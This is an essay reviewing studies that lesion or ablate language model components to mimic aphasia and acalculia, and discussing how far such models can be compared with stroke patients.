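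In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported a likeness between damaged language models and people with aphasia. They studied OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, which has 64 alternative MLP blocks per layer, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. They trained copies of each model on speech by people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which components contributed most to that learning. They then damaged up to 2% of those components in the original models, mainly by replacing their weights with random numbers.

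The models were scored on a text version of a clinical aphasia test. Their scores fell as the damage increased, and fell further than when the same number of random components were damaged. In OLMoE, damaging the components linked to Wernicke's aphasia lowered scores more than damaging those linked to Broca's. In OLMo, the two types of damage eventually led to similar scores.

These scores are weak evidence that the models had different types of aphasia, because each combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number. Models A and B in the worked example show how much such a number can hide. The intact models also scored only 0.2 to 1 point above the clinical cut-off for aphasia, so a small drop in score was enough to put them below it. The paper illustrates the difference in type with answers to "How are you today?", to which OLMoE with Broca damage replied only "Yes".

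In May, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compared individual symptoms instead. The researchers zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix at a time in five models with about 1 billion parameters. They used another language model to score 112,426 responses from 2,528 ablations, along with 6,000 human texts. All the symptoms they looked for appeared in the models, but in different proportions from those in people:

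| Symptom | Human texts | Ablated models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech therapists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' texts. A classical type of aphasia fitted 50 of the 306 human texts and none of the 255 from models. Some of the difference may arise because the models always chose the most probable token, which encourages repetition. Rare symptoms also have little opportunity to occur together.

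In October, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched directly for ablations that produced aphasia-like answers. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three classes of aphasia and "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and mechanical loops. They then removed attention heads until the classifier gave the target label to a model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich. They succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

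The heads found by the search were not specific to one type of aphasia. For the same model and task, the ablations for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads, about three times as many as expected by chance. On other prompts, the ablated models still had language problems, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. Ablating these heads therefore made one particular answer resemble the intended type, but did not produce a lasting deficit of that type.

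In the same study, the researchers also steered intact models by adding the average difference between the models' activations on patients' speech and on healthy speakers' speech. Excluding scrambled answers, human experts identified the intended type of aphasia in 65% of new answers for Broca's and 63% for Wernicke's. But steering may make a model imitate the patients' speech rather than lose an ability. A model can write like someone with aphasia on request, so these results are weaker evidence about damage.

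### Why the aphasia studies disagree

The studies differ in how they chose the damage and what they counted as success.

| | Choice of damage | Measure | Important control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Components that helped a model learn patients' speech | Total score on a clinical test | The same number of random components |
| *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* | Each type of weight matrix, at many depths | Rates and combinations of symptoms | Human texts scored in the same way |
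| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Heads that made one answer look aphasic | Type of aphasia according to a classifier | A category for scrambled text, and new prompts |

Their results are mostly compatible. A targeted ablation can lower a clinical score more than a random one, even if the symptoms it produces are unlike a patient's. A search can also find a few patient-like answers when most ablations produce none. Wang and colleagues' random control ablated the same number of components but did not match them for general importance to language, so it could not show that the targeted components were specific to aphasia.

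Models and patients can also be compared by the mix of errors they make, instead of by a total score that combines several symptoms. The October study describes work by Yang and colleagues, who used models that process both images and text to reproduce the full mix of picture-naming errors made by individual patients. Damage to early layers stopped the models from answering, damage to middle layers produced words related in meaning to the correct ones, and damage to late layers produced invented words. A match may be easier to find in this task because naming single pictures is narrower than conversation.

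An arithmetic study could avoid the main difficulties by using only arithmetic problems to choose which components to ablate and by fixing the patient's profile in advance. It should then test the ablated model on new problems and formats, and count non-numerical or repetitive answers separately from other errors, because a model that repeats "7777" has not necessarily lost the multiplication table.

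### Earlier simulations of lost arithmetic

In 1992, McCloskey and Lindemann simulated acalculia by weakening the connections of MATHNET, a small network they had trained on single-digit multiplication facts. The damage impaired large problems more than small ones, which resembles the human problem-size effect. But MATHNET had seen small problems more often during training, and Bullinaria's results suggest that this may explain the difference, since frequently practised items generally survive damage better. The likeness therefore depends on whether, and how much, people practise small problems more often than large ones.

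In another early simulation, damaging the hidden units of a simple network produced types of error similar to those of patients with acalculia. Problems with 0 or 1 were very resistant to the damage, as they are in some patients. The network had no explicit rules, so patients' scores alone are not enough to conclude that they use a rule such as "anything multiplied by 0 is 0", although such a rule would also explain the scores.

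Gawin (2024), in *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations*, built an associative memory that used 900 hidden units to learn single-digit additions. Gawin removed some of these units before training, so the experiment tested whether the network could still learn.

| Hidden units removed | Additions learned | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 132 |
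| 10% | 100% | 157 |
| 12% | 98.77% | 400 |
| 50% | 51.85% | 400 |

Gawin concludes that even slight damage can cause difficulties with arithmetic. But the score of 98.77% corresponds to one wrong answer in 81, so the loss at 12% damage is tiny. The design is closer to developmental dyscalculia, which Gawin set out to model, than to acalculia. Simulating acalculia would require training the network first and removing units afterwards.

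Even then, the network would be a poor match for someone who can calculate. When Gawin withheld 20% of the additions from training, the intact network failed all of them. After learning to add 2 to other numbers, it also got every problem in the table for 1 wrong. It had memorised specific answers without learning a general method of addition, so damage could make it lose only facts.

### How strokes differ from ablations

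Most strokes result from a blocked artery, so the damage follows the blood supply. The left middle cerebral artery, for example, supplies the main language areas and much of the lower parietal lobe. One blockage can therefore impair both speech and calculation even if they depend on different tissue. In an ablation, by contrast, researchers can remove components from several layers because those components help with addition.

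This difference makes it misleading to compare how often deficits occur together in patients and in models. It matters less when asking whether one ability can survive without another. Researchers can partly control for it by also ablating components without regard to their function, such as random heads from neighbouring layers, but no arrangement of heads in a transformer corresponds to the area of the brain supplied by an artery.

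Patients also recover, and Bullinaria points out that relearning can strengthen, remove or even reverse a dissociation, depending on what the system practises. An ablated model does not relearn unless someone trains it again, so it most resembles a patient tested soon after a stroke, such as those Mihulowicz and colleagues examined within two weeks. Researchers could imitate later recovery by retraining the damaged model and repeating the tests at intervals. Patient data exist for such a comparison, because Smaczny and colleagues studied which damaged connections still affected multiplication in the chronic stage.

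A patient's change of strategy is harder to match in an ablated model. Davies describes a common assumption in neuropsychology that damage can remove parts of the mind but cannot add new ones. Patients may still use their intact parts in new ways, as ATH perhaps did when she slowly worked out subtractions. A model's backup heads also compensate for ablation, but researchers can hold these heads fixed, unlike a patient's strategy.

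Models also receive tokens, while patients see symbols or hear words. Presenting problems in several formats can show whether the deficit depends on the tokens. A model that must answer at once has only a fixed number of layers in which to calculate, whereas a patient given more time can count on their fingers or check an answer. Many current models can write out intermediate steps, which gives them further passes through the network, so a researcher can test the same ablation with immediate answers and with written working. If written working restores subtraction, the model has kept a slower method, much like ATH.

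The evidence from models is better in some ways. The intact model provides an exact baseline, whereas few patients took an arithmetic test before their stroke. Researchers can also damage many copies of the same model and publish the full range of results. This is especially useful because, in Plaut's analysis, equal amounts of damage to his network had such varied effects that a single case could be misleading.

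Neuropsychologists assume that healthy people share the same basic mental organisation, so they can combine evidence from different patients. This assumption is less safe for language models, because the attention heads that matter for arithmetic in Llama-7B may have no equivalent in GPT-J. Researchers can test the assumption by repeating an ablation study in several models, including models that differ only in their random starting weights.

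People and models learn arithmetic differently, and this difference is the hardest to control. Even a close match in accuracy, errors and the effects of graded damage would therefore not show that a model and a patient had lost the same mental process. Training models on different mixtures of recited facts and worked calculations could test whether learning history changes which operations fail together, but it would not reproduce how children learn arithmetic.
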